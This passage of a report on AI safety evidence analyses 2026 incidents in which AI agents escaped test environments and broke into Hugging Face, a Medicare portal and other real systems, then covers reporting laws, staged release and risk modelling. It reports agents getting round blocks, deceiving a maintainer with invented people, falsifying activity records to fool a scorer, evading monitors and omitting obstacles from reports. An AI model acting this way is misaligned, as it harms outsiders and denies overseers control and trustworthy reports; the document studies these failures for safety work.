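- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it.
- An unreleased model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

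On 24 September the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked some of the agent's requests and the agent found a way round this. It reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

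### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had an incident of its own in late July 2026 and published enough detail for a worked calculation. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

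The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the rate p at which 10 or more of the 122 runs would go wrong only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(122, k) p^k (1 − p)^(122 − k) = 0.025, summed from k = 10 to k = 122.

Here C(122, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 122. The solution, 4.0%, is the lower end of the interval. The upper end, 14.6%, is the failure rate at which the chance of 10 or fewer runs going wrong is 2.5%.

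Averaging over seven models hides a large difference between them. The next table separates them, using AISI's counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0–14.6% |

These intervals are too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions and traced most of them to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

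Even a perfect interval would apply only to this test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. The agents had not been told to leave outsiders alone, and the runs were not monitored live. Ordinary customer sessions have few of these features, so the rate in them is probably far lower than 8.2%. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

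Anthropic's figures give a rate of 6 in 141,006, or 1 in 23,500, which is about 1,900 times lower than AISI's. The gap is weak evidence of whose models are safer. AISI looked only at runs of one difficult challenge with the internet open, and it counted lesser acts such as leaving public messages for other agents. Anthropic counted only break-ins, across every run in which a model could have got online. Four of its six runs came from the same scenario, and counting them as one event gives 3 in 141,006, or 1 in 47,000.

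### How close the Hugging Face break-in came to severe harm

An assessor can apply the NRC's precursor method to the Hugging Face break-in, but must first define an accident. One plausible choice is agents tampering with something Hugging Face distributes and so damaging many of its customers' systems.

| Step towards the accident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Agents leave the closed test environment | Completed by 9 July |
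| They break into a company that many others rely on | Completed on 11 July |
| They gain administrator-level access to parts of its systems | Completed in under 13 hours |
| They alter software or data that customers use | Not completed. An agent drafted a change to private code, which never reached the live service |
| The alteration damages many customers' systems | Did not arise |

OpenAI's own monitoring did not stop the agents, because OpenAI linked them to the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July, a week after it ended. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, but the attack had slowed by then because many runs, including those of the agents coordinating it, had ended early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why those runs ended. The agents had also found little that helped with their tasks. Of these causes of the attack's slowing and end, only Hugging Face's response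 was a safety measure.

The NRC's analysts would now use a risk model of the plant to calculate the chance of core damage. Nobody has such a model for a group of AI agents, so an assessor has to guess. The figures below are invented to show how much the guesses matter.

| Question | Optimistic guess | Pessimistic guess |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agents have kept their access for much longer? | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
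| Would they have altered something that customers use? | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Would nobody have noticed before it did serious damage? | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| All three | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40 |

The nuclear regulator would class 1 in 100,000 as a minor precursor. Its threshold for a "significant" precursor is 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 40 is 25 times that.

Most of the gap comes from uncertainty about what the agents would have done next. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy. Neither aim required damaging anyone's systems. But the agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they joined it anyway, so an assessor can't assume they would have refused to go further.

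The agreed scope of METR's investigation did not include whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Further experiments would be difficult because the investigators couldn't query the research model, and OpenAI stopped all use of it on 25 July. A similar model might notice that a simulation was a test and behave differently.

The agents also influenced one another. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. Suppose that each of the 700 attackers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a destructive step. If they acted independently, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would take it. If they always acted together, the chance would be 1 in 1,000, but all 700 would take the step.

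OpenAI argues that its customers' agents work under stronger controls. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack forbidden infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. This is evidence that a similar incident is much less likely to start in ordinary use, although it comes from OpenAI itself and from the kind of test that had already gone wrong.

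### What incident counts leave out

Researchers often use public databases to count AI failures. Editors of the AI Incident Database have collected cases since 2020, mostly from news reports. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify that database's incidents by type and severity, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news coverage.

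OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) shows the limits of an incident database entry. An AI system wrote the summary, the entry is dated 1 September although the events took place between April and July, and it covers all three break-ins together. Anthropic's disclosure adds one, three or six to a count of incidents, depending on the unit counted. Like the other two databases, the monitor has no denominator for calculating an incident rate.

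Company reports are more detailed, but they often lack a usable denominator too. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in the test. The share that attacked Hugging Face was 3.5% if that means 20,000 agents, and 0.8% if it means 90,000. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 is unusual because it is exact.

Developers also found most of the incidents late. The table shows how long each took to find its own agents' unauthorised actions.

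| Incident | First unauthorised action | Found by the developer or tester | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 24 July | About 3 months |

Only one of the four affected organisations is known to have detected its own breach. Hugging Face noticed its break-in, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is investigating why its systems missed the breach. One detection in four is consistent with any detection rate from under 1% to about 80%. The true rate is probably towards the low end, because the sample includes only breaches that somebody eventually found. If only 1 in 4 severe failures comes to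 light, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no known failures rises from 3/n to 12/n.

Companies choose much of what the public learns about incidents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, until Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. In Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the company accepts that such incidents need more openness. OpenAI also set the dates that METR's investigators could examine, which excluded the agents' earlier message boards in May and their later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they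 stand by their conclusions.

It can be hard to tell who or what caused an incident. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in when it found that they held credentials Hugging Face already knew an attacker had taken. In Australia, the government first named three other websites that the agent might have affected, then concluded that its visits to them had been normal.

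The cause of a confirmed incident can remain in dispute. Anthropic considers its three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that everything they could reach was simulated. That explanation fits the runs in which the model mistook real systems for part of the exercise, but it fits the four Opus 4.7 runs less well.

### Reporting duties

Regulators could reduce selective reporting by making incident reports compulsory, as nuclear regulators do. California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the voluntary code of practice explains how.

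| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Similar incidents, after amendments that brought the act close to SB 53 | 72 hours |
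| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |
| | Deaths | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The incidents listed in California's SB 53 are mostly accidents, whereas those of 2026 were precursors. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in any of them, so only the clause on deception might apply. That clause excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The agents did falsify parts of their own activity records, and Wijk and colleagues found such changes in about 7% of the records they examined. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and a developer could argue that this didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A law written like the US rules for nuclear plants would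 require a report of the break-in itself, whatever its consequences.

The EU's rules cover more of these events because they count a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had submitted an incident report to EU regulators about the wiki. In the Medicare case, TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* says that OpenAI found the breach on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. Those 30 days are twice the longest deadline in the table.

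Mandatory reporting doesn't automatically give outsiders data. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only an annual anonymised summary, starting in 2027. The EU code doesn't require regulators or developers to publish incident reports. So far, the public has learned about the 2026 incidents from the companies' accounts, METR's investigation, governments and journalists. None of the three sets of rules requires developers to report how many sessions their agents completed, so outsiders couldn't calculate a failure rate even from a full list of reports.

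### An unsafe trend or useful small failures

One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. AISI also regards its own incident as a sign of where the technology is heading. This kind of deception had previously existed mostly in theory or in staged tests, but in this incident agents deceived real people without anyone telling them to.

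The dates of the incidents are weak evidence that they are becoming more common. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review started after the Hugging Face incident. Such searches would produce a burst of discoveries even if the underlying rate had been steady for a year. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry, though they show that the risk is real.

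OpenAI's training records are better evidence of a worsening trend. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, OpenAI found that the model probed its surroundings beyond its task more often as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. In some cases, training had rewarded a model for succeeding by forbidden means. Because OpenAI reviewed the whole run, more thorough searching can't easily explain the rise. The result covers one family of models, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, but other developers also train their models by rewarding success on difficult tasks.

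The more hopeful view is that these incidents were the kind of small failures from which other industries learned to prevent large ones. The damage was limited, and the organizations involved responded. AISI is adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring of tests. OpenAI is rebuilding its research environment, and both it and Anthropic paused some of their work. Companies also learned from each other quickly, since Anthropic found its three break-ins three days after OpenAI disclosed its own.

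OpenAI's record from May to July shows that developers don't automatically learn from warnings. Its agents had got onto the internet by 26 May, and around that time an internal team saw them using a message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board, but they decided that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents found a new way to leave messages, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face. Similarly, NASA had seen damaged booster seals on many flights before it lost Challenger.

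Nuclear precursors became useful partly because an outside body analyses them and can require changes. METR has called for independent researchers to investigate serious AI incidents in a similar way. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to trace misbehaviour to the training that reinforced it and to check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, which could be a large part of the time a model is on sale.

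Future counts may also be too small to show whether the remedies worked. Suppose Anthropic reviewed another 141,006 comparable runs and found three with break-ins instead of six. If the true average were still six, Anthropic would see three or fewer about 15% of the time, so the drop would be weak evidence that its models or its tests had become safer.

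## Staged release as a source of evidence

If a developer can't show in advance that a model is safe, a staged release can limit the damage while the developer finds out. Access starts with a few users or a few uses and widens as the model's operating record grows, so that each stage provides evidence for the next. Engineers have worked out how large each step can be for aircraft and automated vehicles.

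### Approving an aircraft for its first six months

As described earlier, Rushby and colleagues argue that about 1,000 test flights can be enough to approve an airliner, because regulators need confidence only in a small fleet's first six months, and each safe period supports the next. Their rule of thumb for the size of each step is that, if a regulator is more than 90% confident that the software has no catastrophic faults, the safe flights so far should make up at least a tenth of all the flights, past and future, that she wants to be confident about. A thousand test flights would support a total of 10,000. In the earlier example, ten aircraft brought the total to 8,200 safe flights after six months, which would support about 100 aircraft for the next six months.

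An aircraft type whose fleet grew that fast could reach 62 million flights in two and a half years. When Rushby and colleagues wrote, the Airbus A320 family had flown about that many in about 25 years, so airlines expand their fleets much more slowly than the rule allows. The rule depends on the regulator's high confidence in the software, which comes from development standards. An assessor of a system that relies on machine learning starts with less confidence.

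### How large the next step can be

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out what an assessor can conclude from weaker prior assumptions, using a growing fleet of automated vehicles as their example. The assessor supplies only P, her prior confidence that the vehicle's design will never cause an accident. She does not specify how often it would crash if she is wrong, so conservative Bayesian inference assumes the least favourable rate.

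Suppose the vehicle is faulty, and let x be the chance that it would have got through its record so far without an accident. The chance that the fleet gets through a further period k times as long as the record is then

(P + (1 − P)x^(k + 1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P)x),

and the method uses whichever x makes this lowest. With P at 80% and k at 3, the worst x is about 0.61 and the result is about 90%. The worst case is a vehicle that is good enough to have probably survived so far but bad enough to crash soon.

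The table gives the prior confidence that an assessor needs, from the paper's figures.

| Length of next period, compared with the record | To be 90% sure of no accident | To be 95% sure | To be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times as long | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times as long | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

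In the bottom row, the assessor needs to be almost as confident before seeing the record as she wants to be after it, so the record adds very little. It adds much more when the next step is short. A sceptic with 26% prior confidence could approve a next period a fifth as long as the record. But she would need 38 steps to go from 1 million total uses to 1 billion, while an assessor with 80% prior confidence would need five.

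### A test fleet that grows from one car to nine

In one of the paper's numerical cases, each test car drives 10,000 km a month. The decision maker is 80% confident that the cars have at most one accident per 100 million km, near the human average, and wants to be 90% confident that each new period will have no accident. An accident rate that low adds only about 1% to the risk over the first 100 vehicle-months, so Bishop and colleagues treat it as zero for this early phase. The table above then gives k = 3, so the fleet may drive three times as far as it has already driven.

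| Month | Cars | Vehicle-months so far, at month's end | Further vehicle-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 39 vehicle-months last 4.3 months. Each further month without an accident extends the period.

The rule can't justify the first month because there is no record yet. The only support for release then is the 80% prior, which leaves up to a 20% chance of an accident. The chance of an accident at some point across all the stages is also up to about 20%, although the risk at each step after the first looks like 10%.

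A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster, so Bishop and colleagues convert the allowance to calendar time. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total driving grows with the square of time, and the safe period is √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the time so far. For k = 3, a year of accident-free growth supports one more year. Sudden growth shortens the period sharply. In another example, a developer runs five vehicles in a restricted place, such as a mine, for two years. That record supports ten more years with the same five vehicles, but only about ten months if the factory starts adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year keeps the period above 15 months.

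Bishop and colleagues require that the vehicle and its use not change, unless the developer can show that the changes don't make it less safe. The early driving must also resemble the later driving, which is difficult with one test car that can't visit every region the fleet will serve. A single accident removes all of the confidence, because it disproves the belief that the vehicle would never cause one. They consider this a reasonable response to an early accident, but it makes the method unsuitable for long-term use of a vehicle that is acceptably safe but still crashes occasionally.

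### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who works on automated vehicles, argues in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that building confidence through test driving alone exposes the public to undue risk. He makes the same objection to arguments that start from a belief that the system is "probably perfect", as both methods above do, and to releasing software updates in phases.

The rule allows up to a 10% chance that the test fleet will have an accident over its next 390,000 km. Human drivers with one accident per 100 million km would have about a 0.4% chance over that distance, so the public could face up to 25 times the normal risk. A regulator could demand 99% confidence instead, but would then need to be 98% confident that the vehicle was safe before it had driven at all.

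Koopman proposes building confidence in the safety case instead of accumulating mileage. Bishop and colleagues describe related work in which Koopman and others use near misses as well as accidents to update the case during operation. The standard ANSI/UL 4600 includes this strategy. Suppose a test car brakes late and narrowly misses a cyclist. If the developer counts only accidents, the trip adds to the clean record. But if the safety case claims that the car always detects cyclists in time, the near miss disproves that claim, and the developer should find out why the car braked late before adding cars.

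This is a better rule for deciding when to stop, though it doesn't remove the risk to the first cyclists. The developer still has to judge whether its first safety case is good enough for a public road. Bishop and colleagues could also count near misses as failures. They say safety engineers would usually prefer this, but that logs may reliably contain only serious accidents.

### Restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

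OpenAI first restricted Astra because of a test of its capabilities. According to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities, and it paused some work on the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, even if the company does not plan to release it.

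OpenAI began the release on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI restricted the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

A first stage of a few days is too short to build much of a record. Suppose the first organisations ran 1 million sessions without a severe failure, and an assessor had 80% prior confidence in the model. The rule would allow another 3 million sessions, about one day's use for an agent that handles a billion sessions a year. The first stage could reveal common faults, but it could hardly justify the size of the second.

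The cyber restriction lasted longer because it depended on who was using the model and for what. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity agents, on 5 November. A clean record among the first testers would have been weak support for wider access to hacking tools, since people OpenAI had selected were less likely than the public to misuse them.

### The September pause and the shelved model

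OpenAI's next restriction was a response to an escape during training in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It then had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

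OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI says this will continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research said in late October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The repairs were good grounds for resuming in a more restricted setting, but 11 days without training gave no evidence about how the models would behave in that setting.

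OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of what the company wanted. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model had problems staying within its permissions and telling users what work it had done. Better results on both might have allowed the October release. OpenAI instead moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November.

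The new model reached paying ChatGPT users and outside developers on the first day, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI put it at the Critical level for hacking and at the High level for speeding up AI development, a first for one of its publicly released models. The company also expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. The first problem resembles one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, though the two may differ in severity. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and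 so reads similar scores as a sign of losing ground. That may be too pessimistic, but similar scores are weaker evidence than they were for GPT-6 Astra when the model recognises the tests more often.

OpenAI cited tests of ability and behaviour, an escape, and repairs as its reasons for these decisions. It did not cite a count of failure-free use for any decision, so its restrictions limited exposure but provided little of the evidence that Bishop and colleagues' method requires.

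### Which failures a small first stage can reveal

Staged release suits failures that people notice quickly, that do little damage at first, and that increase in proportion to use, such as an agent deleting files without asking. If GPT-6 Astra behaved in real use as it did in OpenAI's coding simulation, its first 100,000 sessions would contain about 60 serious but recoverable acts of this kind. A developer that monitored those sessions could correct the cause before millions of people used the agent. Because the users are real, the evidence also depends less on how well a test imitates them.

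GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, less than half the six-month first stage in the aviation argument. The old model's record is evidence for the new one's safety only if the developer can justify believing that the new model is no worse.

Hidden failures are harder to allow for. OpenAI took 54 days to find that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and since July it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so a long delay is a realistic assumption. If use of an agent doubles every week and a severe failure takes eight weeks to discover, only sessions more than eight weeks old can count as clean, and they make up 1/256 of the total. A developer with 256 million apparently safe sessions would then have a usable record of 1 million.

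A small stage doesn't limit the damage from some harms. Nine test cars can injure only the people near them, but if one user of a limited release obtained working instructions for a biological weapon, or one agent copied itself beyond its operators' reach, the result could be as bad as after a full release. The developer couldn't learn from the failure and try again, and a 10% chance of failure per stage would be far too high. Lowering that chance to 1 in a million over a period much longer than the record would require being almost that certain beforehand that the system wouldn't fail.

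A model may put people at risk before any outside user has access to it. The break-ins of 2026 happened while developers and evaluators were running the agents themselves, sometimes with hacking filters switched off. A release plan that starts with selected customers therefore leaves out a stage that has already harmed others.

OpenAI has since begun to include work before external release in its staged process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages, research, internal use and external use, with a safety review before a model advances. In the first stage, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it acknowledges that making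 them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. Such documents are closer to Koopman's proposal than to a count of safe sessions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so an outside body will be able to check part of the first stage.

By December, OpenAI was also proposing stages that depend on capability. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise them as confidence in safety grows. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing a limit, and for the first limit the proof would focus on whether people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this requirement. The standard could already be hard to meet, since the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra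 reports that the model is better than its predecessor at evading some tests of monitoring.

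## Risk models and expert estimates in place of failure data

Evidence from a staged release can't justify the first stage, and some harms must not happen even once. Several research groups therefore propose calculating such risks in advance by splitting the path to harm into steps and estimating each one, as nuclear engineers do for core damage. Nuclear engineers can base many of these estimates on failure records for pumps and valves, but AI risk assessors have to rely on expert judgement for many of theirs.

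### Bands, scenarios and networks

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have an assessor go through what an AI system can do, what it knows, and which tools it can reach, and trace how each could lead to harm. She also works backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. She then places each risk in a broad band of likelihood and a broad band of severity, rather than calculating exact probabilities for events without a history, and writes down her assumptions.

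An assessor can estimate the likelihood of harm from misuse by multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If she puts these at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the result is 1 in 10,000. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 370 to 1 in 270,000. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so the combined error would more typically be about sevenfold. Reporting a band that covers a factor of ten is more honest than reporting a single number.

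Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, find that this kind of search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, so they choose a few representative ones. For each, they use historical data to estimate the yearly damage without AI, and experts estimate how much AI would change it.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) want to set risk limits precise enough to trigger a decision, such as pausing a release. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

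Suppose a company will pause a release if the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack on a power grid exceeds 2%. Experts put this chance at 4% if the company's model can plan such an attack and 0.5% if it can't, and they think there is a 20% chance that it can. The overall risk is 1.2%. The model then passes a test that 90% of capable models and 10% of others pass. This raises the chance that it can plan an attack to 69% and the overall risk to 2.9%, so the company pauses the release.

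If the experts had said 2% instead of 4%, the same test result would have given a risk of 1.5%, and the company would have gone ahead. The network handles the test result correctly in both cases, but the decision depends on the experts' estimate of a quantity nobody has measured.

A Bayesian network needs more probabilities when events have more possible causes. An event with three possible causes, each present or absent, needs 8, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

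| Method | Source of the numbers | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk bands | Test results and assessors' judgement | A band for likelihood and one for severity | Too many possible scenarios |
| Scenario models | Historical data, then experts' estimates of what AI changes | Yearly damage, with a range | Only the chosen scenarios count |
| Bayesian networks | Test results, incidents and experts' estimates | The chance of crossing a limit | The number of probabilities needed |

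### Ransomware against small companies

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine scenario models of cyberattacks. In one, a criminal team of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. It steals the company's files, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. The model calculates yearly damage by multiplying the number of such teams, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

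Criminals don't publish staff lists, so Murray and colleagues estimated the number of teams by starting from a wider group and narrowing it down.

| Group | Share kept | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of ransomware gangs | – | 700 |
| Teams of about ten people | About a third | 200 |
| Those that attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Those that both steal and encrypt files | 40% | 32 |
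| Those that break in through software flaws | 29% | About 10 |

Some of these shares are much less certain than they look. Sources put the share of teams that both steal and encrypt files at anywhere from 30% to 96%, though they weren't all counting the same thing. Murray and colleagues chose 40% because it came from the most directly usable source. Using 96% instead would put about 22 teams in the last row.

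They estimated the number of attempts in three ways. The attackers' working hours would allow about 150 a year, the number of known successes implied 350, and attackers who wanted one ransom payment a month would need 400. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the working hours.

The estimated chance of success is about 10%, so ten teams making 200 attempts each per year would succeed about 200 times. About 30% of successful attacks lead to a payment, and the teams ask for about $100,000 on average, which gives roughly $6 million a year in ransoms. The risk model's damage estimate also has to include victims' repair costs and lost business.

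The paper estimates 1 to 40 for the number of teams and 75 to 500 for the attempts. The two low ends together give about 8 successful attacks a year, and the two high ends give 2,000. Both estimates are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction. A rough calculation that treats their errors as independent gives a range of about 20 to 1,000. To combine the uncertainties, the paper uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and records the total.

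### Adding AI to the scenario

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, such as getting in, gaining more access and finding valuable files. The model multiplies the chances of the steps, estimating each one as if the previous step had succeeded. If an attack had seven steps that were equally likely to succeed, a 10% chance overall would mean about a 72% chance at each. Raising each step to 80% would roughly double the overall chance to 21%, so an AI that helps a little with every step can matter as much as one that solves a single hard problem.

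Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate these changes, and nine accepted. They showed the experts hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked how an AI that could solve a given task would change the number of teams and attempts, the chances of success and the damage. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons and then revised their estimates.

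The researchers also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer the questions as five imaginary experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of teams, were up to 70% lower. Lowering all three quantities in the scenario by 70% would reduce the yearly damage by a factor of 37.

The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total damage, in places more than ten times as large. Their average was above the middle half of their distribution because a minority of very high estimates raised it. The scenario therefore multiplies an uncertain baseline by an increase on which the experts and the language model disagree widely.

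Only the language model estimated AI's effect in the other eight scenarios. In two of them, large-company ransomware and state espionage, its estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's assumption that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The reduction is also partly an artefact, because the language model gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

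### Why each kind of input is weak

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of the workshop with 22 experts, explains why better versions of these numbers are hard to get. A benchmark can show that a model has an ability, but not how often people will use that ability or how much damage they will do with it. The ransomware risk model's benchmarks consist of hacking tasks, so they are a poor guide to other abilities, such as deceiving employees by email. Benchmark results also go out of date. Models solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025 and about 55% by that autumn.

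Historical records have gaps and biases, and estimates of the same damage can vary widely between sources. Measuring what AI adds also requires knowing what attackers would have achieved without it, which will become harder to observe as attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders can't see. The workshop paper suggests that researchers may eventually have to run experiments in which some recruits use AI and others don't.

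Expert judgement is meant to fill these gaps, but experts also rely on tests and incidents to calibrate their estimates. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Language models are cheaper than experts and always available, but using one to judge the danger of similar models is circular, and a capable model might give biased answers if it recognised the purpose of the questions.

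Another problem is that most risk models treat the factors they combine as independent. Ten factors have 45 pairs that might be related, and an AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Ignoring such links can make the calculated risk much too low, as it can for a nuclear plant's two generators.

### Why back-testing is difficult

An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, which is called back-testing, but nobody can back-test a model of an AI catastrophe that has never happened. The workshop participants pointed out that showing such a model is accurate would require comparing it with the very outcomes it is meant to prevent.

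Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the attack rate can be. By the 3/n bound, however, ten years without an attack would rule out only rates above about one attack every three years. That record could show that an extremely pessimistic model is wrong, but it couldn't confirm an optimistic one.

Researchers can instead test parts of a risk model. If the model includes an estimate that AI doubles a beginner's chance of completing one step of an attack, they can check that number with a controlled experiment. Even if they confirmed the estimate for every step, they still wouldn't know how many people would attempt the attack or whether the model had left out another route.

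### How accurate experts are without a record

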